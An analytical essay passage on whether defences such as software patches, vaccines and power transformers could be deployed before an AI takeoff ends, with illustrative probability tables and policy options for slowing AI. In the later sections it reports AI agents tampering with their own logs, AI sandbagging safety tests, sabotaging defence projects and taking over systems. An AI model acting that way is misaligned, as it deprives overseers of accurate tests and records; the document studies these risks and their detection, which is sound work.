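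Regulators moved faster in the covid-19 pandemic, but only for limited uses. Building Design+Construction reports that the maker of Grignard Pure, an air treatment based on triethylene glycol, reapplied for federal approval in April 2020. In January 2021 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) granted emergency exemptions for Georgia and Tennessee. The EPA later listed six states in which the exemption covered certain indoor spaces. The first exemptions took nine months, which is fast for a regulator but three times the length of the shortest takeoff. In a far worse epidemic, officials could accept less evidence, as the FAA did for temporary cockpit bars, if they judged the germ more dangerous than the vapour.

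### Transformers and new factories

Large transformers change the voltage of electricity as it moves from power stations to long-distance lines and on to cities. A grid can't work normally without them, and few owners could replace several at once. Waits for new ones rose from around 50 weeks in 2021 to an average of 120 in 2024, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market*. A plan made in 2024 using the 2021 figure would have underestimated the wait by more than a year.

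| Equipment | Waiting time | When |
|---|---|---|
| Switchgear, which controls and isolates circuits | 44 weeks (10 months) | Mid-2025, average |
| Power transformers | 128 weeks (29 months) | Mid-2025, average |
| Transformers that connect power stations to the grid | 144 weeks (33 months) | Mid-2025, average |
| High-capacity transformers | Up to 4 years | May 2026, longest |

The transformer averages come from a survey reported in Power Magazine, and the switchgear figure comes from Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025). The 2026 figure is an estimate by PwC analysts, reported in ESS News' *US transformer market faces severe supply constraints* (2026). It is a maximum, so it does not prove that the average rose after 2025.

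A government could use a priority rating to move its order to the front of the queue, as one did for armoured trucks, but until factories expanded, this would only delay another buyer. Power Magazine reports that the supply of power transformers in 2025 fell an estimated 30% short of demand. Demand for transformers used at power stations had grown by 274% since 2019, partly because of new data centres. AI development is therefore competing for equipment that people would need to repair the grid after an attack by AI. According to Wood Mackenzie's *Mind the gap*, manufacturers plan to expand in the United States, Mexico and South Korea, and developers are already booking production slots further ahead.

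An 18-month takeoff leaves time for other kinds of grid protection. Utilities could buy switchgear, and the supply of smaller transformers for local networks has improved. They could also disconnect control systems from the internet and practise running substations by hand, which requires trained staff more than new equipment. Utilities with spare transformers could agree to share them. None of this would restore the grid quickly if an attacker destroyed many large transformers at once, so the grid would still depend on a small number of critical machines.

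How long other defences that need new factories would take depends on their design. A large order for sensors or air cleaners made from ordinary parts might take about as long as the armoured trucks, which reached half coverage in 17 months. Anything that needs its own chemical plant or forge is more likely to take as long as rubber or shells did.

### The chance of finishing first

The verdicts above assume that the length of a takeoff and the speed of a defence are known. A simple calculation allows for uncertainty in both. Let $T$ be the length of the takeoff and $M$ the mobilisation time, meaning the time from decision to half coverage. Assume that $T$ and $M$ are independent and lognormal, so the logarithm of each follows a bell curve. Each is then as likely to be more than twice its median as less than half of it.

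The defence finishes first when $\ln T - \ln M$ is above zero. That difference also follows a bell curve, whose centre is the difference between the two medians' logarithms. The chance of finishing first is therefore

$$P(M < T) = \Phi\left(\frac{\ln(T_{\text{med}}/M_{\text{med}})}{\sqrt{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_M^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function and $\sigma_T$ and $\sigma_M$ are the spreads of the two logarithms.

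All the inputs below are illustrative. The takeoff's length has a median of 18 months and a spread of 0.8, so it lasts between 8 and 40 months about two-thirds of the time. The median mobilisation times are roughly those of a patch on managed systems, the covid-19 vaccines and an order for power transformers. The spreads are guesses.

| Example | Median mobilisation time | Spread | Chance of finishing first | With a six-month recognition lag |
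|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 2 months | 0.7 | 98% | 78% |
| Vaccine | 11 months | 0.4 | 71% | 53% |
| Transformers | 30 months | 0.5 | 29% | 23% |

For the vaccine, $\ln(18/11)$ is 0.49 and the square root of $0.8^2 + 0.4^2$ is 0.89. Their ratio is 0.55, and $\Phi(0.55)$ is about 71%. The last column adds six months to each median and leaves the spreads unchanged. This lag lowers the patch's probability by 20 percentage points and the transformers' by only six, so hesitation removes most of the advantage of a fast defence.

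A longer takeoff gives each defence a better chance of being ready in time, but their ranking changes little. With a median takeoff of 3 months, the chances are 65% for the patch, 7% for the vaccine and under 1% for the transformers. With a median of 60 months, they are above 99% for the patch, 97% for the vaccine and 77% for the transformers.

Different recognition lags can change the ranking. If officials took a year to order the patch but ordered the vaccine at once, the patch's chance of being ready in time would fall to 59%, below the vaccine's 71%. Such a delay is realistic, since the armoured vehicles had a recognition lag of 27 months.

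A stricter coverage target can also change which defence is more likely to be ready in time. Suppose near-complete patching takes a median of 60 months, in keeping with Log4Shell's long tail, with the same spread of 0.7. It then has a 13% chance of finishing in time. A production drive that reaches near-complete output in 36 months, as synthetic rubber did, has a 23% chance with a spread of 0.5. So patching would be the best choice for limiting widespread damage, but it could be worse than a production drive against an attacker who needs only one opening.

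The illustrative takeoff distribution is also narrower than the forecasts justify. Its 31% chance of a takeoff under one year is close to Lifland's 30%, but its 81% chance of one under three years is well above his 60%. A lognormal curve that fits both of his odds has a median of about 25 months and a log standard deviation of 1.4. With that curve, the chances of being ready in time become 95%, 71% and 45%. The wider range of outcomes favours the transformers, because they finish in time mainly in slow takeoffs.

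The least realistic assumption is that takeoff length and deployment time are independent. AI that shortened the takeoff would probably speed up some defences too. If the logarithms of the two times had a correlation of 0.5, the vaccine's chance of being ready in time would rise from 71% to 76% and the transformers' would fall from 29% to 23%. This example keeps the medians the same, so it leaves out any general speed-up from AI.

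### When the work begins

The chance of finishing also depends on when a government starts relative to the takeoff. The next table keeps the three examples and the takeoff spread of 0.8, and changes only the median time left.

| Starting point | Median time left | Patch | Vaccine | Transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder arrives | 18 months | 98% | 71% | 29% |
| Public incident halfway through the takeoff | 9 months | 92% | 41% | 10% |
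| December 2026, if the Automated Coder arrives six months later | 24 months | 99% | 81% | 41% |
| December 2026, on the forecast of November 2026 | 13 months | 96% | 57% | 19% |

The last row comes from a forecast by Lifland and colleagues, which gave roughly even odds of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028. That milestone comes before superintelligence, and the forecast assumes that nobody slows development. If a government waited for the Automated Coder and it arrived in June 2027, about seven months would be left on that forecast, and the chances would fall to 88%, 31% and 6%.

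The Automated Coder is also an awkward signal to wait for, because it would be reached inside one company, which might not announce it. Even METR needed weeks inside Anthropic to estimate the effect of AI on research there. Without its own access to the companies, a government that planned to act on the milestone would recognise it late, which would delay every defence.

A public incident is easier to see and can bring quick decisions. The FAA relaxed its rules on cockpit doors four weeks after the attacks of September 2001. But an incident may come too late or fail to persuade anyone. Roadside bombs in Iraq did not at first persuade the Marine Corps to buy better vehicles. An incident can also come before the takeoff, as the break-in at Hugging Face did. A government that had decided to act when that happened would already have been at work in December 2026.

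Starting in December 2026 would help most with defences that take a long time to deliver and do not depend on knowing the exact threat. At the average wait of mid-2025, a transformer ordered on 1 December 2026 would arrive in May 2029. The glycol vapour studies that BlueDot Impact describes, if started that month, would end between June and December 2028. The stock of 30 million respirators is due by the end of 2027, about when Lifland and colleagues put the odds of top-expert-dominating AI at even.

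## How AI could speed up or defeat the defenders

In the past cases, people worked at human speed, and many of the threats, such as viruses and misread dates, could not plan. During a takeoff, helpful AI might let defenders deploy faster than they did in those cases, but hostile AI might plan against them and make them slower.

### Steps that AI could shorten

In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin is optimistic about defending software as well as defending against disease. He expects a superhuman bug-finding tool to help attackers mainly while only they have it, because developers with the same tool can find the bugs in their code before releasing it. He expects the remaining bugs to be mostly in software where security matters little or where people struggle to define what the program should do, and he thinks the systems that keep people alive fit neither description. He accepts that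 many computer security experts are less hopeful.

Project Glasswing supports only part of this argument, since its AI found flaws much faster than maintainers fixed them. The argument is also stronger for new programs than for old machines whose owners have to install something. Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that people build defences early even when they can. In the discussion of Buterin's essay that Kokotajlo (2025) opened with *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, he asked why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of delusions that chatbots had encouraged.

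MacAskill and Moorhouse, in their Forethought paper, agree with Buterin only in part. They expect AI to speed up mathematics, computer science and computational biology the most. Fields that need slow or expensive experiments, including drug development, would gain less. The same distinction applies to the steps of an emergency effort:

| Step | What AI could shorten | What would still take time |
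|---|---|---|
| Noticing the threat | Searching logs, test results and genetic sequences | Persuading officials that the evidence is real |
| Deciding | Drafting options and estimating their effects | Argument, votes and notice periods |
| Designing the defence | Most of the work | Experiments that check the design |
| Repairing software | Finding flaws, writing and testing fixes | Getting each owner to install them |
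| Building a factory | Drawings, schedules and the search for parts | Casting, construction and trial production |
| Testing a medicine | Recruitment, paperwork and analysis | Immune responses and watching for side effects |
| Delivering it | Bookings and delivery routes | Transport, injections and consent |

### A vaccine at ten times the speed

The next table uses Moderna's covid-19 vaccine to show how much time AI could save. It is based on the actual length of each stage and the assumption that AI makes part of the work ten times faster. The fixed part, which AI does not speed up, is waiting and physical work.

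| Stage | Actual days | Fixed days (assumed) | Days with the rest ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 2 | 0 | Under 1 |
| Making and checking the first trial doses | 63 | 42 | 44 |
| Phase 1, until phase 2 began | 74 | 42 | 45 |
| Phase 2, until phase 3 began | 59 | 42 | 44 |
| Phase 3 and the FDA's review | 144 | 88 | 94 |
| Distribution, to half of American adults | 121 | 91 | 94 |
| Total | 463 | 305 | 321 |

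The fixed days in phases 1 and 2 allow 28 days between doses and two weeks for the immune system to respond. In phase 3, they allow 28 days between doses and about two months to collect safety data. The split for the last two stages is a guess that physical work made up two-thirds of manufacturing and three-quarters of distribution.

The total falls by 31%, from about 15 months to ten and a half. Infinitely fast AI would save only another 16 days. Design, the step AI is best placed to speed up, originally took two days. Even if robots also made manufacturing and distribution ten times faster, the effort would still take about 200 days, because most of the remaining time is spent waiting on the people in the trials. By accepting weaker evidence, regulators could shorten that wait more than AI could.

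A 31% cut would still be useful. If it applied to the 11 months from decision to half coverage, the chance of the vaccine reaching half coverage before the takeoff ended would rise from 71% to 83% for a median takeoff of 18 months, and from 7% to 15% for a median of three months. Software defences don't have to wait for an immune response, so AI could save a larger share of the time wherever one organisation controls both the code and the machines.

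Buterin would not accept that physical work stays this slow. The *AI 2027* scenario includes nanobots by 2030, and he imagines an automated process that discovers a germ and produces instructions for adjusting people's immune systems against it, as well as a wearable device that makes and injects treatments as needed. If these existed, the fixed days in the table would mostly disappear.

The AI tools that would help defenders most would probably appear near the end of a takeoff. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models an 18-month takeoff that accelerates as AI takes over more of the research. The AI reaches the midpoint of the model's capability scale after about 15 months and covers the second half in three. Defenders would then have their best tools for only the last few months, too late to start building a conventional factory. Gan chose the model's settings to illustrate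 such a takeoff, so this timing follows from the assumption of acceleration, not from measurement.

### Attackers speed up too

The reworked vaccine case changes only the defenders' speed, but Dario Amodei fears that the threat could grow quickly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he worries that within 6 to 12 months a group of AI agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thinks the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Fixing software flaws after such an attack began would be like handing out a vaccine after the epidemic had peaked.

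The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, warns that attackers may have the advantage in some fields because defenders cannot develop or deploy a countermeasure in time. In the most worrying case it considers, AI capabilities would jump every week or even every day. An organisation that needs six months to test a fix would then always be working on an old threat. IFP says the evidence for such risks is limited but considers them plausible if automated research greatly speeds up progress.

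Davidson makes the best case for the defenders in the discussion under Kokotajlo's post. An AI that needs new factories or robots to take over would have to build them too, which could take years. He therefore thinks a friendly AI six months behind the most advanced one could still protect people. Kokotajlo thinks a six-month lead is probably too big, because the stronger AI could find an unexpected strategy or sabotage the defences. He would be more hopeful if several companies stayed within three months of the leader, but he expects making an AI trustworthy to delay a company by more than three months.

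The production drives support Davidson's view for attacks that need new heavy industry. Synthetic rubber took two years to reach half its planned output, even with the highest priority. The drives offer little evidence about attacks through software or an existing laboratory. A hostile AI would presumably choose the quickest route open to it, so the slowest routes are a poor guide to how much warning people would get.

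### Hidden warning signs

Decision-to-deployment times start when officials decide to act, and officials rarely do so without evidence. An AI that planned to attack would have a reason to hide that evidence, for instance by deliberately performing badly on safety tests that measure dangerous skills. If officials saw clear evidence only when a quarter of an 18-month takeoff remained, the vaccine's chance of being ready would fall from 71% to 16%, and the patch's from 98% to 78%.

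Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) say in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that hidden misbehaviour would also make it hard to tell whether safety research was working. Companies could measure gains in ability more easily than gains in safety, so automated research might speed up ability more than safety. But companies can monitor AI systems continuously, and the systems leave records that human employees do not, such as logs of their reasoning. Those records help only if they are accurate and complete, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to tamper with theirs.

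The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch a company that deliberately taught its AI to underperform on tests. The auditors could train the AI further on the tested skill to see what it can really do, and use other AIs to search the company's research for signs of the deception. If an AI underperformed on its own initiative, the research would contain no such signs, although the extra training might still expose it.

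Lifland adds that a deceptive AI would have to stop people from finding a reliable test of its goals, perhaps for a long time. He thinks a superintelligence could probably do this, but that having to do it might seriously constrain an AI only somewhat better than people. If he is right, the best chance to detect deception would come early in a takeoff, when the evidence of danger is also weakest.

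Defenders can also look for the attack itself. Buterin suggests continuously sequencing genetic material from the environment, which would reveal an unfamiliar virus even if every AI denied that it existed. The monitors would have to be in place before the virus was released, and people would have to trust the software that analysed the samples.

### Depending on the AI that people distrust

The time saved in the vaccine example also depends on the AI trying to help. In the same discussion, the researcher Abram Demski points out that in *AI 2027* the defensive technologies would come from AI and that the best AIs belong to one coalition. If a defence threatened the coalition's plans, the AIs could fail to produce it or produce a poor version. He doubts that more AI companies would solve this, because they would train their systems with similar methods and data.

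Davidson answers that sabotage would be risky for the AI. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defence projects and ask human experts for their own list. If the experts had a great idea that was missing from the AI's list, the company would have some evidence that the AI was holding back and could train it to stop. He thinks few companies would go to this much trouble.

Kokotajlo expects the AI to escape suspicion anyway, and compares it to OpenAI today. In his view, outside experts could list reforms that would stop OpenAI from gaining too much power, and it would be carrying out few of them, but this doesn't convince the public that it is malicious. An AI could likewise fund impressive defence projects and neglect the ones that mattered. He accepts that the check would work better if everyone at the AI company wanted strong defences and distrusted the AI. The disagreement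 is therefore largely about whether the staff would already be suspicious, which depends on how well the AI had hidden its intentions.

Buterin's optimism also assumes that the leading AI does not control all the local authorities responsible for physical security, and that it cannot disable everyone's computer defences at once or persuade people that they need no defence. He hopes that AI running on people's own devices, loyal to each owner, could help them resist manipulation. Since full adoption would take too long, he suggests starting with politicians, civil servants and the programmers who make important decisions. Kokotajlo replies that in the scenario's worst ending nobody has learned how to make an AI loyal to anyone.

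An older or simpler tool that people already understand would avoid much of this dependence but lose much of the speed. Defenders who let a superhuman AI design, test and approve a vaccine might finish sooner than in the reworked case, but they would have no independent reason to believe the vaccine was safe.

### Institutions that do not speed up

Decisions may be the hardest step to accelerate. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of the last century running ten times faster, in which case the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, also describes political institutions as very slow to act.

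Rapid AI progress might also push governments to act. Chan, Padarath and colleagues expect it could attract political attention, and that AI forecasting tools could help officials prepare, but they warn that pressure to act could produce hasty or unenforceable rules. CISA's quick work on its three-day patching rule suggests a body with clear legal powers can decide quickly, even if compliance takes months.

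### Buying more time

Governments and companies could also lengthen the takeoff. Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because AI was then too weak for researchers to learn much from it about dangerous behaviour. He wants the time mainly for research on making AI trustworthy, but a slower takeoff would also give vaccine makers and utilities longer to finish their work.

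The AI Futures Project sets out four ways the US government could slow its own industry:

- **A temporary pause.** Companies would use all their computing power to serve customers and none to improve their AI.
- **Minimum shares of computing power.** Companies would spend, for example, 70% on customers and 25% on safety research that they publish. This would leave 5% for making AI more capable.
- **A limit on the AI used for research.** Companies could use only models that finished training at least, say, nine months earlier.
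- **A risk ceiling.** Independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government would cap it at around 1% a month.

The project sees the pause as a stopgap while the government sets up one of the other rules. It prefers a risk ceiling in the long run, but says a ceiling would need the most preparation and would depend on assessors resisting pressure from companies and politicians. In its worked example, a full-speed takeoff carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and a ceiling cuts this to around 40%. These inputs are invented for illustration.

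By the project's calculations, rules that set fixed shares of computing power add most of their time early, while AI is still relatively weak. The age limit slows the later part of the takeoff more. Under it, the public would probably also get each model before its developer could use it for research, so defenders could use a new AI to find software flaws before it helped to build its successor.

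Limits weaker than a full pause would add little time. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejected a full pause and proposed legislation with a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that this would delay top-expert-dominating AI by a median of 3.5 to 5 months if the rule began in January 2027 and covered every improvement. The 14-day wait that Amodei promised to try at Anthropic would add about four weeks if the company kept it up throughout the takeoff. Delaying a large training run by six weeks while other research continued would add only two or three days, although Lifland thought his model slightly underestimated the effect.

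The next table adds different delays to the median takeoff of 18 months and keeps the earlier spreads. The defences are the vaccine, with a median time of 11 months, and the order for power transformers, with a median time of 30 months.

| Time added | Median takeoff | Vaccine ready in time | Transformers ready in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | 71% | 29% |
| 4 months, about what a 60–90 day wait might add | 22 months | 78% | 37% |
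| 12 months | 30 months | 87% | 50% |
| 24 months, the upper end of Amodei's "year or two" | 42 months | 93% | 64% |

Adding 12 months to the takeoff raises the vaccine's chance of being deployed in time by 16 percentage points and the transformers' by 21. The transformers gain more because many takeoffs that would have been too short for them become long enough. This calculation lengthens short takeoffs by less than 12 months and long ones by more. If a pause instead added exactly 12 months to every takeoff, the chances would be 97% for the vaccine and 52% for the transformers. The vaccine would benefit most, because even the shortest takeoff would last at least a year.

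The added time helps defenders only if somebody uses it. IFP defines pacing as moving people and computing power from the riskiest automated research to spreading existing AI more widely, making AI safer, or making society better able to withstand attacks. That computing power could then go directly into defence. If a pause instead left the chips serving ordinary customers, vaccine makers would have more time but no extra computing power.

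The value of a delay is harder to predict for AI safety research than for a vaccine programme, where planners can look up how long the last one took. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) uses the AI Futures Project's example to examine whether a company could both meet a risk ceiling and finish within 30 months (18 at full speed plus 12 of delay). It could do both only if safety research were at least 57% as productive as he assumed, and nobody has measured the real figure. He found that an early burst of safety research, followed by development along the original path, could cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8% if the research was productive enough.

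### The limit set by a rival

A country can slow down alone only while it stays ahead. The AI Futures Project estimates the American lead over China at roughly four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped. Chinese companies learn a good deal from American models and methods, so their progress would slow too. The 12-month row is therefore about the most the United States could add on its own, and doing so would use up its lead.

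Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* gives the same 12 months for a rival that starts six months behind to catch up, partly because he fitted his model to the project's estimate. In the model, the rival initially gets about 81% of its progress from the leader's work. If it had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and a government that had planned on a year would have far less time than it expected.

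If only the leader slows down, the danger to the world could rise. In Gan's model, when the rival keeps racing, an age limit or a risk ceiling lowers the leader's own risk but raises global risk. Both rules slow the leader late in the takeoff, so the rival can catch up when AI is already very capable. Minimum shares of computing power avoid this by spreading the delay more evenly. The age limit could therefore help defenders by giving them new models earlier, but also expose them to more danger from abroad.

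The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei does not want any slowdown to let China overtake the United States and its allies. He supports tighter controls on chip exports and better protection against the theft of AI models, which could lengthen the American lead. IFP recommends similar steps. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that this lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

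Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than any American lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate that agreement. He would resume development only if talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China.

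An agreement to pause would also last only a limited time. Both countries would keep adding computer chips during the pause, so the longer it lasted, the faster a country that cheated could pass the other. In Gan's example, the time the trailing country needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of a pause to under six after two years. The leader then has less time to respond to cheating, and both countries must spend more on checking each other. After about 19 months, the checks would cost more than the agreement was worth to at least one side. Safety research that both sides could verify would extend the agreement to 25.5 months. Halving the cost of monitoring instead would extend it to about 32.

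Neither government welcomed the slowdown Amodei first proposed. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused it, while the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold back China's AI. The White House has since taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a move Amodei welcomed in November. A hotline might help governments recognise an incident sooner, but it would not slow AI research.
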